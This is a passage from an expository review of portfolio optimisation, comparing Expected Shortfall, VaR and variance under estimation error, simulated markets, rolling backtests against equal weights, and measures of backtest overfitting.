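A portfolio of 100 shares would need 7,200 scenarios, or nearly 29 years of daily returns, for a 5% error. For a 10% error it would need 3,500, or 14 years. With that smaller sample, which is 35 scenarios per asset, the reported ES is also about 10% below the true minimum.

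Fitting a normal distribution helps a good deal, but the calculation assumes that returns are normal, so the investor has guessed the right family of distributions. The boundary also remains. *The instability of downside risk measures* (2008) analyses the same failure for VaR and ES under normal returns with estimated parameters. Caccioli and colleagues had to rely on simulation for fat tails. With 50 assets and returns from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, they needed about 3.7 times as many scenarios as with normal returns to reach a 5% error at the 97.5% level.

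They conclude that "nobody should be using Expected Shortfall for the purpose of portfolio optimization". The sentence adapts an earlier conclusion about another estimator and applies more narrowly than it sounds. The main calculation assumes independent normal returns with equal variances, no required return, and no limit on any weight. They argue that correlations leave the conclusion unchanged, and that a required return or fat tails would make the problem worse. Their case against Expected Shortfall is strong for large institutional portfolios but much weaker for an investor who spreads money over ten funds and has five years of daily returns. That investor has 125 scenarios per fund, which is ample according to the table, unless the tails are as fat as in the simulation.

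The absence of limits on weights matters more. A ban on short selling guarantees that a minimum exists, as do some of the penalties on large weights covered in later sections. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that limits hide the instability without removing it. If one asset dominates by chance in the sample, the optimiser buys as much of it as the limits allow, and in the next sample it may do the same with another asset. They consider this worse in one respect, because an infinite position is obvious and a position at its limit may go unnoticed. They are right that the weights can still swing widely from sample to sample. But an investor who cannot borrow or sell short can lose no more than the money invested, so the ban prevents the unlimited growth in true risk at the boundary.

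A longer record does not remove every problem of this type. *Mean-$\rho$ portfolio selection and $\rho$-arbitrage for coherent risk measures* (2020) proves that even in a market without real arbitrage, an investor who knows the true distribution may be able to raise the expected return without limit and without raising the measured risk. Among coherent measures, only the worst possible loss rules this out in every such market. That measure is impractical under the true distribution. On a finite sample it becomes the largest loss in the sample, and the ten-asset table shows how often false arbitrage occurs under that measure.

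### Small errors in the model

Other proofs favour ES. In *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019) consider an investor who has a model X of the market and chooses a position with the lowest risk under X. The true market, Z, is unknown to the investor. The paper calls a risk measure robust if, for at least one optimal position, the insolvency gap (its risk under Z minus its risk under X) shrinks to zero as Z approaches X. A slightly wrong model should then make the reported risk only slightly wrong. The definition does not require the position to be optimal under Z.

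VaR fails this test, as an invented example shows. Suppose a bank must raise 10 million today by promising payments in a year's time. No payment may exceed 100 million, and the interest rate is zero. The bank's model describes next year by a number between 0 (calm) and 1 (crisis), with all values equally likely. Buyers pay more for money that arrives in a crisis, so a promise to pay 1 million if the number falls in a narrow range around x sells for 2x million times the probability of that range.

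The bank could promise 10 million in every state, which would raise 10 million and give a VaR of 10 million. To minimise VaR at 99%, it should instead promise 100 million in the worst 1% of states, which raises 1.99 million. It can then raise the other 8.01 million by promising only 8.17 million in all other states. VaR falls from 10 million to 8.17 million, but the bank now has a 1% chance of having to pay 100 million.

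The next table shows what happens to this position if the true chance of the crisis states is 1.1%.

| Risk of the VaR-minimising position, in millions | Chance of crisis 1% | Chance of crisis 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | 8.17 | 100 |
| ES at 97.5% | 44.9 | 48.6 |

VaR jumps because it does not depend on the size of the payments in the worst 1% of states. The optimal position therefore makes those payments as large as the rules allow and uses the whole 1%, leaving no margin. Embrechts and colleagues prove that, under weak continuity conditions, VaR-minimising positions have such a jump exactly at the quantile. If nothing caps the payments, VaR has no minimum.

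ES changes gradually in the example because it averages over the large payments, while VaR depends only on the loss at a single cutoff. A bank that minimises ES would also choose a different position, because every position that raises 10 million has an ES of at least 10 million at the 97.5% level. The bank can do no better than promise 10 million in every state. In other problems the ES-minimising position may contain a jump, but the proofs show that its ES still changes continuously with the model.

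The result for ES holds only under certain conditions. Without a cap on losses, ES has an optimal position only if no state's price is more than 1/(1 − β) times its probability, which is 40 times at the 97.5% level. ES is also not robust in general if two models count as close whenever they differ only by a tiny probability of an enormous loss, because that loss can greatly change the average. Embrechts and colleagues add that minimising ES on historical data may be as problematic as minimising VaR when losses are so heavy-tailed that their mean may be infinite.

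An earlier paper by Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) reached the opposite ranking, concluding that VaR is more robust than ES to small changes in the data. Embrechts and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that paper holding the position fixed. Investors minimising VaR will hold a different position from investors minimising ES, so comparing the measures on one position leaves out how the choice of measure changes what investors hold.

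They also tried a distributionally robust version of VaR in one simple setting, where the investor minimises the worst VaR over all models within a distance ε of X. The solution moves the jump further into the tail. In the bank example with ε = 0.005, the bank would promise 100 million only in the worst 0.5% of states and 9.09 million elsewhere. VaR is then robust by their definition, but the bank still has a small chance of an enormous loss.

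### Goodhart's law and the UBS example

Wang presents the result as a form of Goodhart's law, in which being a target distorts some risk measures much more than others, with VaR as the main example. Banks choose positions with the official measure in mind, so the incentive to lower it takes effect before anyone measures a position. The Basel Committee made VaR the official measure of banks' market risk in 1996 and later switched to ES, keeping VaR only for testing models against outcomes. The same incentive now applies to ES. Papp, Kondor and Caccioli (2021) note in *Optimizing Expected Shortfall under an $\ell_1$ constraint* that a lower ES means a lower capital charge, so banks gain by minimising it. As of 2021, the EU's Solvency II rules for insurers still used VaR.

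Wang's example is UBS, which built up top-rated debt securities before the 2008 crisis. According to an account Wang quotes, the bank's CDO group noticed a "free lunch" in its own risk systems and decided to keep the securities instead of selling them. Wang also cites the insurer AIG, which sold protection against losses on the safest slices of such securities. In August 2007 the head of AIG's financial products unit said it was hard to imagine losing even one dollar on those trades.

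Both cases resemble the VaR-minimising position, with a small, steady income and a rare, enormous loss. They are weaker evidence that VaR caused the positions, because the quoted account does not show that UBS was minimising VaR, and the traders' pay or faith in the ratings could have led to the same purchases. The account also does not show that ES would have revealed the risk. If the bank's model gave the securities almost no chance of a large loss, ES from the same model would also have been close to zero. Switching to ES accounts for losses beyond the quantile only if the model includes them.

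### Why the two results do not conflict

Embrechts and colleagues prove that ES is robust, while Caccioli and colleagues advise against minimising it, but their proofs concern different errors. Robustness describes the limit as the true model approaches the investor's model while the set of allowed positions stays fixed. The robustness proof gives no rate of convergence, so it does not establish how large the error is when the investor's model is some distance from the truth.

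A scenario set is a model in this sense, and a poor one when there are few scenarios per asset. As with variance, a sample that describes a single fixed portfolio fairly well can be badly wrong about the portfolio the optimiser picks from many. If the number of assets N stays fixed while the number of scenarios T grows, this error vanishes and the two results agree. But if N grows along with T, the sample never becomes accurate enough across all portfolios to reach the limit on which the robustness proof relies.

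How much ES improves on VaR therefore depends on the investor's main source of error. For a bank with a few well-understood risks and access to options, the main problem is the jump in VaR, which ES removes. An investor with hundreds of shares and a few years of returns gains little from switching to ES, because false arbitrage affects both measures. For that investor, the number of scenarios per asset matters more than the choice of measure.

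## Experiments in simulated markets where the true risk is known

The proofs describe averages and limits. To find out how large the error is for a particular number of assets and months, researchers invent a market:

1. Choose a return distribution. This is the true market.
2. Draw a history of T returns from it, which is all that the imaginary investor sees.
3. Find the weights with the lowest in-sample risk on that history.
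4. Measure the risk of those weights under the distribution from step 1, by formula or on a much larger fresh sample.
5. Repeat with new histories.

Nobody can carry out step 4 in a real market, where the true distribution is unknown.

### Five stock indices in three invented markets

Lim and colleagues based their invented markets on five US stock indices, including the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite. They took the means and covariances from 299 months of returns between 1984 and 2009, and built three markets with increasingly heavy loss tails:

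- In the normal market, returns always follow a normal distribution.
- In the exponential-tail market, 5% of months are crashes. Every index then loses about one standard deviation plus a random amount, the same for all five, that averages 10%.
- In the power-tail market, 5% of months are also crashes. Each index loses about five of its own standard deviations, multiplied by a random factor that is at least 1 and can be very large.

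For each market, the experiment used 50 simulated histories of 50 months, 50 of 200 months and 50 of 400 months. Each history yielded two portfolios, one minimising ES at the 99% level and the other minimising variance, with short selling allowed and no required return. The table gives the lowest and highest monthly ES in each set of 50 portfolios, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent).

| Market | Months | True ES, minimising variance | True ES, minimising ES | In-sample ES, minimising ES |
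|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | 465–560 | 465–723 | 165–380 |
| Normal | 200 | 463–481 | 466–657 | 314–494 |
| Normal | 400 | 463–472 | 464–562 | 377–497 |
| Exponential tail | 50 | 2,298–2,391 | 2,204–11,120 | 188–4,706 |
| Exponential tail | 200 | 2,332–2,374 | 2,202–4,258 | 1,020–4,738 |
| Exponential tail | 400 | 2,339–2,376 | 2,194–2,876 | 1,240–3,439 |
| Power tail | 50 | 990–2,151 | 1,043–2,758 | 255–687 |
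| Power tail | 200 | 974–1,764 | 1,007–1,403 | 480–837 |
| Power tail | 400 | 980–1,580 | 988–1,177 | 555–946 |

In the normal market with 50 months of data, every investor who minimised ES saw an in-sample ES of 380 basis points or less, while no portfolio had a true ES below 465. In the exponential-tail market, the worst of the 50 portfolios had a true ES of 11,120 basis points, or 111% of the money invested. Investors can lose more than they invest because they can sell short. The in-sample figures vary partly because some histories happen to contain fewer crashes than others. A 50-month history has about a 1 in 13 chance of containing no crash, so about four of the 50 investors would have seen none.

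The power-tail market has the heavier tail but the lower ES figures because the two markets crash differently. In the exponential-tail market, the random part of the loss is the same for every index, so no portfolio whose weights add up to 1 can avoid it. In the power-tail market, the indices fall in fixed proportions to one another, so an investor can cancel most of the loss by shorting the most volatile index.

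Minimising variance usually gave a lower true ES than minimising ES did, even though the aim was a low ES. With 50 months of data, its results also varied much less in the normal and exponential-tail markets, and somewhat less in the power-tail market. Minimising ES caught up only in the power-tail market, where its worst result with 400 months of data was 1,177, against 1,580 for minimising variance. Sample variance is a poor guide in that market because a few crash months dominate the sums of squares. However, 400 months is more than 33 years, and Lim and colleagues regard 50 months as the realistic case. The ranges also allow only a rough comparison of the methods, because each end comes from a single history out of 50.

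Lim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a required return of 40 basis points a month. They let the investor know the true mean returns, so that errors in the means played no part. These are the results for 50 months:

| Market | True ES, minimising variance | True ES, minimising ES | In-sample ES, minimising ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 613–691 | 621–942 | 171–588 |
| Exponential tail | 2,721–2,992 | 2,736–10,610 | 1,053–4,957 |
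| Power tail | 1,110–1,242 | 1,123–1,778 | 469–916 |

When the investor also had to estimate the means, the choice of risk measure hardly mattered. In the normal market with 50 months, the true ES ranged from 470 to 2,210 when the investor minimised variance and from 490 to 2,150 when the investor minimised ES. A portfolio with a true return of 40 has an ES of at least about 612, so the portfolios below that figure must have missed the required return. The published version of the study, *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization* (2011), concludes that ES is "fragile" as a basis for choosing portfolios.

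*Minimizing Shortfall* (Goldberg, Hayes and Mahmoud, 2011) simulated an easier case than five assets and 50 months, which give ten scenarios per asset. It used ten assets with independent, normally distributed returns and 1,000 to 7,000 scenarios, or at least 100 per asset. The angle between the optimised weights and the true best weights was well below the average for weights picked at random, which is about 35 degrees. Beating random weights is a low standard, but the result agrees with the sample sizes that Caccioli and colleagues calculated.

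### Bias and exploitation

The in-sample ES can be too low because the estimator underestimates ES for any portfolio, or because the optimiser picked a portfolio that fits chance features of the sample. To separate these two causes, Lim and colleagues also drew portfolios at random and compared each one's in-sample ES with its true ES. The in-sample ES of the random portfolios was slightly too low on average, while that of the optimised portfolios was generally much further below the true value.

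The first error is the estimator's bias. The ES calculation minimises Rockafellar and Uryasev's function F over the threshold α, which fits the threshold to the sample even when the weights are fixed. The second error, exploitation, is the extra gap caused by the optimiser also fitting the weights to the sample.

With 50 months of returns, the in-sample expected shortfall (ES) at 99% is the largest loss in the sample. In the normal market, the largest of 50 losses averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean loss, whereas the true ES is about 2.67 standard deviations above it. The best portfolio in that market has a true ES of about 463, so its in-sample ES would average about 387, a downward bias of 76. The 50 investors who minimised ES saw figures between 165 and 380. All were below 387, and the lowest was 222 below it, nearly three times the bias.

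Measuring the chosen portfolio on scenarios that the optimiser never saw removes exploitation but not bias, because the same estimator is used on the new scenarios. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) addresses this bias for entropic risk, a measure that gives exponentially more weight to larger losses. The method fits a distribution to the data and draws many artificial samples from it to estimate how much the estimator understates risk on average. It then adds that amount to the risk estimates, including those from validation data.

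Both errors grow with the sampling error in the scenarios. Exploitation also grows with the range of portfolios the optimiser can choose from, because a wider range gives it more chances to find one that looks safe by accident.

### Minimising a different measure from the one that matters

The risk that the investor will bear is the sum of three terms:

out-of-sample risk = in-sample risk + bias + exploitation

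Minimising the measure of interest makes the first term as small as possible, but it may increase the third by more than it lowers the first. Minimising a substitute gives a higher in-sample figure for that measure, but is still the better choice if it reduces bias and exploitation by more than it raises the figure.

Helmut Mausser and Oleksandr Romanko, two IBM researchers, had already found that an investor who wants a low ES at one level can do better by minimising ES at a lower level. The best substitute level approaches the target level as scenarios are added. In *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based Value-at-Risk* they tested the same idea for VaR. They chose 100 international shares with nearly normal monthly returns and generated 1.5 million scenarios that matched the shares' historical statistics. One million of these stood for the truth. The rest supplied 25 samples, from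 which they optimised on between 1,000 and 20,000 scenarios without short selling. These are the average results for VaR at 99% with 1,000 scenarios, in basis points:

| What the optimiser minimised | In-sample VaR | Out-of-sample VaR |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | 315 | 459 |
| ES at 99% | 381 | 464 |
| ES at 85.4% | 403 | 432 |

The lowest possible VaR was about 416. Minimising VaR directly gave the lowest in-sample VaR and an optimism of 144. Minimising ES at 85.4% gave the highest in-sample VaR of the three, but an optimism of less than 30 and the best portfolio. The pattern was similar for 100 shares with strongly non-normal returns, where the three out-of-sample figures were 561, 565 and 529 and the best ES level was 92.4%. Mausser and Romanko concluded that the best portfolios have an in-sample VaR that is "good, but not too good".

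A small gap between in-sample and out-of-sample risk does not guarantee a good portfolio. With 20,000 scenarios, minimising VaR directly was too slow to find a good solution within the 30-minute limit. The resulting portfolio had a VaR of about 452 both in-sample and out-of-sample, so the risk figure was accurate, but minimising ES instead gave a portfolio with a VaR of 417.

Mausser and Romanko found the 85.4% level by trying 500 levels and comparing the results on the million true scenarios, which a real investor does not have, so the table somewhat overstates the advantage. But the exact level mattered little, since with 1,000 scenarios any level from 56.5% to 98.4% gave a lower true VaR than minimising VaR directly or using an established shortcut for it. As the number of scenarios rose from 1,000 to 20,000, the best level rose from 85.4% to 94.6%, because a larger sample needs less protection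 against sampling error.

Anderson, Xu and Zhang (2014), in *Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, made the same case for investors who want to limit the worst possible loss. They simulated five-day returns on 95 British shares, optimised portfolios on 5,000 scenarios and measured the worst loss on 5,000 new ones, repeating this across 200 samples. The worst loss on the new scenarios averaged 1.23% for portfolios that minimised the largest in-sample loss and 1.04% for those that minimised ES at 97%. ES levels of 95% and 99% gave very similar results to 97%.

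### Why a cruder measure is harder to exploit

The main reason is that each risk measure depends on a different number of scenarios. Out of 1,000 scenarios, ES at 99% depends on the worst ten, so one lucky scenario can change it by a tenth of that scenario's error. ES at 85.4% depends on the worst 146, so a single scenario has little effect. Variance depends on all 1,000. Anderson and colleagues found that the portfolio weights also varied less from sample to sample at lower ES levels, and varied most when the optimiser minimised the largest loss.

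Kondor and colleagues compared variance, mean absolute deviation (the average size of returns, ignoring sign), ES and the largest loss on simulated normal returns. Portfolios that minimised variance were closest to the true best, and those that minimised the largest loss were furthest away. Mean absolute deviation did worse than variance, even though both use every scenario. They also give a geometrical reason for these differences. The portfolios with a given variance form a smooth surface, so a small change in the data moves the best point on it only slightly. For mean absolute deviation, ES and the largest loss, the surface has flat faces and corners. The best point is usually a corner, and a small change in the data can make it jump to another.

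Minimising a substitute for the risk measure of interest does no harm in the long run if the same portfolio truly minimises both. El Karoui, Lim and Vahn (2011), in *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization*, prove this for variance and ES when returns are elliptical. The ES of any portfolio is then minus its mean return plus a constant times its standard deviation, with the same constant for every portfolio. Among portfolios with the same mean return, the one with the lowest variance therefore has the lowest ES. In their simulations, minimising variance came closer on average to the best true combinations of return and ES than minimising ES did.

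The advantage does not hold in every market. Lim and colleagues' crash markets are not elliptical, and in the power-tail market with long histories, the harm from minimising the wrong target outweighed the benefit of the extra stability. Kan and Lassance (2024) show in *Optimal Portfolio Choice with Fat Tails and Parameter Uncertainty* that minimum-variance portfolios themselves perform worse out-of-sample with fat-tailed returns than with normal ones. They advise investors to put less money in such portfolios, and more in the risk-free asset, than calculations based on normal returns suggest.

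The benefit of lowering the ES level also depends on a ban on short selling, which both the VaR experiment and the 95-share experiment imposed. Without the ban, very low levels make false arbitrage more likely.

Investors can also reduce exploitation without changing the risk measure. In *When can we improve on sample average approximation for stochastic optimization?*, Anderson and Nguyen (2019) tested a method called bagging. The investor draws new samples from the T scenarios with replacement, finds the best weights on each and averages them. A chance pattern that appears in only some of the new samples then has less influence on the final weights. For minimum-variance portfolios of five simulated shares, bagging and fitting a fat-tailed distribution to the data before optimising both did better than plain optimisation, but smoothing the sample did not help. Plain optimisation was hard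 to beat on their other test problems, which had only one decision variable.

### What an invented market leaves out

Simulated returns come from one distribution that never changes. Kondor and colleagues chose simulation partly to exclude market changes over time, so that any error had to come from the finite sample. Goldberg and colleagues point out that real volatilities and correlations do change, and they rescale old returns to current conditions before using them. An investor with 400 months of real returns has data from periods when the market behaved differently, so a long real history can help at most as much as a long simulated one.

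The researcher also decides what the investor knows. Anderson and Nguyen simulated returns from a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the investors who fitted a distribution knew that number. Anderson and Nguyen chose simulated returns because results on real ones would depend heavily on whether the investor had chosen the right model. Their experiment therefore shows how useful a correct model is, but not how often investors have one.

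In the 95-share experiment, minimising ES instead of the largest loss reduced the average worst loss by 0.19 percentage points in the simulated market, where the shares moved independently. On actual returns for the same shares, the reduction was at most 0.03 points, but Anderson and colleagues used much shorter histories and test periods in that test.

Nobody in a simulated market reacts to what the investor does. The returns in step 4 are the same whether one bank holds the optimised portfolio or every bank does, so forced selling cannot raise the portfolio's risk. Traders also cannot design securities to look safe under the chosen measure. In these experiments, the optimised risk figure is too low only because of sampling and selection.

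## Results on real market data: backtests and live records

Real returns include the crises and changes that invented markets leave out. Since their true distribution is unknown, researchers measure how a portfolio would have done on returns that did not influence its weights. The usual method is the rolling backtest:

1. Find the weights on the latest T months of returns, for example 120.
2. Hold that portfolio for the next month and record its return.
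3. Add that month to the data, drop the oldest one and find new weights.
4. Repeat until the data run out.

Forty years of monthly data yield 360 out-of-sample returns this way. The weights, like a real investor's, never depend on future returns. But all 360 months come from one history, and a researcher can backtest as many rules on it as they like.

### Fourteen models against equal weights

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, ran this backtest on 14 methods of choosing a portfolio, using seven sets of monthly returns. They compared each method with an equal-weight portfolio, which puts 1/N of the money in each of N assets. The figures below come from their 2006 draft, *1/N*. The assets are ready-made portfolios, not single companies: US sectors, US industries, national stock markets, and US shares grouped by company size and by the ratio of book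 value to market price. N ranges from 3 to 24, and the main results use 120 months of data.

The basic model is Markowitz's mean-variance portfolio, which trades estimated average return against estimated variance. The other models try to limit its errors. Some pull the estimated averages towards a common value, some ban short selling, and some ignore average returns and minimise variance alone. There are three measures of success:

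- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation.
- The certainty-equivalent return is the riskless return that an investor would accept in place of the portfolio.
- Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the investor has to trade each month.

No model was consistently better than equal weights on any of the three. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios for the basic model on three of the datasets.

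| Dataset | Mean-variance, in-sample | Mean-variance, out-of-sample | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National markets | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| Grouped US shares and four market factors | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

The in-sample column reports results for one set of weights fitted to the whole history. An investor with only 120 months of returns to fit would usually see an even more flattering figure.

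The draft illustrates the cause with two assets that both have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula puts 635% of the money in that asset and −535% in the other. Real data gave far more extreme weights, some beyond a million per cent in the industry dataset. This is partly because the last step of the calculation divides the positions by their sum so that they add up to 1, which makes the weights very large when the sum is close to zero.

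The three models with the best out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were versions of minimum variance. One banned short selling, another banned it and required every weight to be at least half of 1/N, and the third mixed the minimum-variance portfolio with equal weights. The long-only minimum-variance portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on four of the six datasets in the draft's tables, but mostly by margins that could be due to chance. Equal weights ranked first on certainty-equivalent return, and almost every optimised portfolio needed more trading than equal weights did.

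In such a test, it is hard for one portfolio to beat another by a statistically significant margin. Suppose two portfolios have monthly Sharpe ratios near 0.2, a correlation of 0.9 and 360 out-of-sample months. The standard error of the difference between their Sharpe ratios is about 0.024, so one has to lead by almost 0.05, about a quarter of its Sharpe ratio, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The test could easily miss a modest real advantage, so the backtests do not prove that optimisation adds nothing. But they give an investor little reason to count on a gain.

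### How much history optimisation would need

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how long the record would have to be before the mean-variance portfolio beat equal weights on average. Let S be the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E that of equal weights. If the investor knows the covariances and has to estimate only the average returns, equal weights win whenever

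S² − E² < N/T.

The left side is the gain from perfect optimisation, and the right side is the loss from estimation error. If S is 0.15 and E is 0.12, the left side is 0.0081. T must then exceed about 3,090 months (25/0.0081) with 25 assets and 6,170 with 50. The full formula, which includes errors in the covariances, raises the 25-asset figure to about 3,240, so most of the loss comes from errors in estimating the average returns.

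With values fitted to the US stock market, the estimate is more than 3,000 months of data (250 years) for 25 assets and more than 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. Investors typically use five or ten years. But the estimate depends heavily on how much better the best portfolio is. With S at 0.40 and E at 0.20, the full formula gives about 320 months for 25 assets.

The 3,000-month figure applies only to the mean-variance portfolio, with normal returns and no limit on short selling. Minimising variance requires far less data. By the formulas of Bouchaud and Potters, an investor who minimises variance using 25 assets and 120 months of returns ends up with a volatility only about 12% above the true minimum.

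### Replies to the equal-weight result

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010, *In Defense of Optimization*) argue that equal weights look good only because the tests estimated expected returns from short rolling samples, which often produce implausible values. When they used longer samples, or invented but plausible expectations, optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights out-of-sample. White, a journalist who interviewed Page, reports that the study covered 13 datasets and more than 50,000 optimised portfolios, and that it called equal weighting "a capitulation to cynicism".

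The two sides agree on more than this suggests. DeMiguel and colleagues also concluded that the estimates of expected returns need the most work, and they used equal weights as a benchmark without recommending them. Kritzman and colleagues are right that nobody should extrapolate five years of average returns. But an investor who replaces those averages with plausible guesses adds knowledge from outside the sample, so the success of that method is little evidence of whether optimising on past returns alone works. Their objection also does not explain why minimum-variance portfolios, which use no expected returns, failed to beat equal weights consistently.

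The backtests imply only that 120 months of returns contain too little information to outweigh the estimation errors. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) go too far when they restate their case and argue that the claim for equal weights implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. In *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019) found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from mean-variance optimisation, even after transaction costs. This supports the narrower reading of the backtests, because the gain depends on a skill that past returns do not supply.

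Other researchers responded with new optimisation rules that beat equal weights. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*, tested 13 of them. All 13 had a higher Sharpe ratio and certainty-equivalent return than equal weights on a standard dataset of 25 portfolios of US shares, grouped by size and book-to-market ratio. Li then formed 6,000 datasets at random from shares listed in the US. No rule significantly beat equal weights in more than 10% of these datasets, and most of the rules did significantly worse on average.

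The choice of dataset explained much of the earlier result. Li proves that equal weights fall further short of the best portfolio when the assets' expected returns are higher and further apart. Grouping shares by characteristics that have gone with high returns in the past probably creates such a spread. The 6,000 datasets all come from the same market's history, so they are not independent tests, but it is much harder to pick 6,000 datasets that favour a method than to pick one.

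Li also proposed a rule that switches between optimisation and equal weights according to the assets' past returns, volatilities and correlations. It beat both on the 6,000 datasets, but it deserves no more credit than the original 13 until it has succeeded on data that Li did not use.

### Does the result still hold?

The original data stopped in 2004. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023, which include the 2008 crash and the pandemic. They kept the 120-month window and charged 0.5% on every trade. Again no rule beat equal weights on every dataset and measure, but the number of significant wins rose from 5 to 19 on the Sharpe ratio and from 2 to 12 on certainty-equivalent return. Gelmini and Uberti suggest that higher volatility in recent years helped the optimised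 portfolios.

The 19 wins are weaker evidence than they look. Twelve rules on six datasets make 72 comparisons, and at the study's 10% significance level, about seven would look significant by luck even if every rule were only as good as equal weights. Twelve of the 19 also come from the two datasets of US shares grouped by size and book-to-market ratio, the kind of data on which all 13 of Li's rules had succeeded.

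As the theory predicts, fewer rules won with 60 months of data than with 120, and more won when Gelmini and Uberti kept all the old data and let the window grow. The growing window also reduced turnover. They also tested a portfolio in which every asset contributes the same amount of risk. It won significantly on the Sharpe ratio more often than any other rule in the main test, but its weights were so close to equal that the gains were tiny. On the industry dataset, for example, its Sharpe ratio was 0.231 against 0.221.

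### A backtest is a sample too

In a backtest, the optimiser uses only returns from before each portfolio is formed, but the researcher can see how each rule performed over the whole period. A researcher who tries 100 rules and keeps the one with the best backtest has optimised over the backtest period, so that rule's record is too good for the same reason that a minimised risk figure is too low.

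Bailey, Borwein and López de Prado (2016), in *Stock portfolio design and backtest overfitting*, showed how poorly a good backtest can predict later returns. They wrote a program that takes any growth curve a fund designer might want, such as a steady 8% a year, and finds the mix of shares that would have followed it most closely in the past. They ran it for ten curves, using monthly returns from 1991 to 2005 for 277 members of the S&P 500. Every portfolio followed its curve perfectly over those 15 years. Over the next ten years, seven lost all their money. The other three did much better than the index, but they did not follow their curves either.

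The perfect fit was inevitable because 277 shares and 180 months of data give the program more weights than observations, so it can match almost any curve, including an absurd one. For the same reason, an investor with 100 shares and 60 months of data can build a portfolio with no apparent risk.

When the program could not sell short, no portfolio was ruined, but none matched its curve, even in-sample. In seven of the ten cases the portfolio still ended ahead of both its curve and the index, with higher volatility than the index. Those gains make the method look better than it is, because the program used companies that were in the S&P 500 in January 2016 and so left out every company that had failed or shrunk before then.

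Other starting years gave mixed results. Bailey and colleagues counted a run as a success if it avoided ruin and had a positive Sharpe ratio relative to the index. With 15 years of data from 1986, nine of the ten portfolios with short selling succeeded. With ten years of data, at most one in ten did, whatever the starting year.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Researchers often guard against overfitting by holding back part of the data for a final test. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, argue that this works poorly in finance. A researcher usually knows how markets behaved in the held-back years and may design the strategy accordingly. Short records leave too little data for both design and testing. Most importantly, the held-back data cannot show how many strategies the researcher tried before choosing one.

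Their alternative measures the selection process. It needs the returns of every strategy that the researcher tried, over the same months, and works as follows:

1. Cut the months into an even number of equal blocks, for example 16.
2. Choose half of the blocks as the in-sample data and find the strategy that did best on them.
3. Rank that strategy among all the others on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat for every way of choosing half of the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

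The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of cases in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median on the other half. An invented example has three strategies and four blocks, with average monthly returns in per cent:

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Q | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| R | −1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

On blocks A and B, P does best, with an average of 2.5, but on C and D it comes last. There are six ways to choose two blocks, and in four of them the winner comes last on the other two, so the probability of overfitting is 4/6, or 67%. A researcher would have done better to pick one of these three at random than to pick the in-sample winner.

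Bailey and colleagues describe one case in which the probability of overfitting was 74%. The chosen strategies had in-sample Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3, but about 78% of their out-of-sample ratios were negative. In a second case, a real investment strategy, the probability was at most a few per cent. A high Sharpe ratio is therefore not enough to tell whether a backtest is overfitted.

The method judges the way of choosing, not the chosen strategy, so a badly chosen group may still contain a good strategy. It also depends on researchers handing over every strategy they tried, which those who most need the test have the least reason to do.

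In *Overfitting in portfolio optimization*, Maggiolo and Szehr applied this kind of cross-validation to neural networks that choose portfolios. The networks commonly scored well on a single held-back period, but those scores did not hold up as evidence of skill. Maggiolo and Szehr then tested almost 30 neural and classical strategies on many different held-back periods and sets of assets. Some networks beat equal weights, but none consistently beat the minimum-variance portfolio without short sales on either the Sharpe ratio or the certainty-equivalent return.

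According to SUPSI, the Swiss university that hosted the project, the networks beat equal weights systematically only when the researchers shrank the weights and tuned the networks carefully. Each tuning decision is another chance to overfit the backtest. The simplest strong competitor, which bans short selling, needed neither step and also ranked near the top in DeMiguel and colleagues' tests. The ban therefore seems to provide much of the benefit that the more elaborate methods aim for.

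A more recent network is designed to minimise variance itself, by removing noise from the covariance matrix. *End-to-End Large Portfolio Optimization for Variance Minimization with Neural Networks* (2025) reports gains that remain after realistic trading costs, exchange fees and borrowing charges, and that persist during market stress. Those gains come from simulated trading on past data, so only a live record can rule out the problems above.

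### Records after launch

Banks sell rule-based strategies to pension funds and other large investors, and the sales material usually shows a backtest. A designer can tune a strategy to the past returns used in the backtest, but not to its live returns after launch. Anyone with both records can compare them.

Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez compared backtested and live returns in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2016), using the 215 strategies with enough data from a database of about 3,000. On average, these had 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live returns, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). LeCompte, in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio.

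Even this understates the problem, because banks withdraw strategies that do badly. *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, an article on Risk.net, puts the fall at 90% for retired strategies, whereas investors typically allow for 50%.

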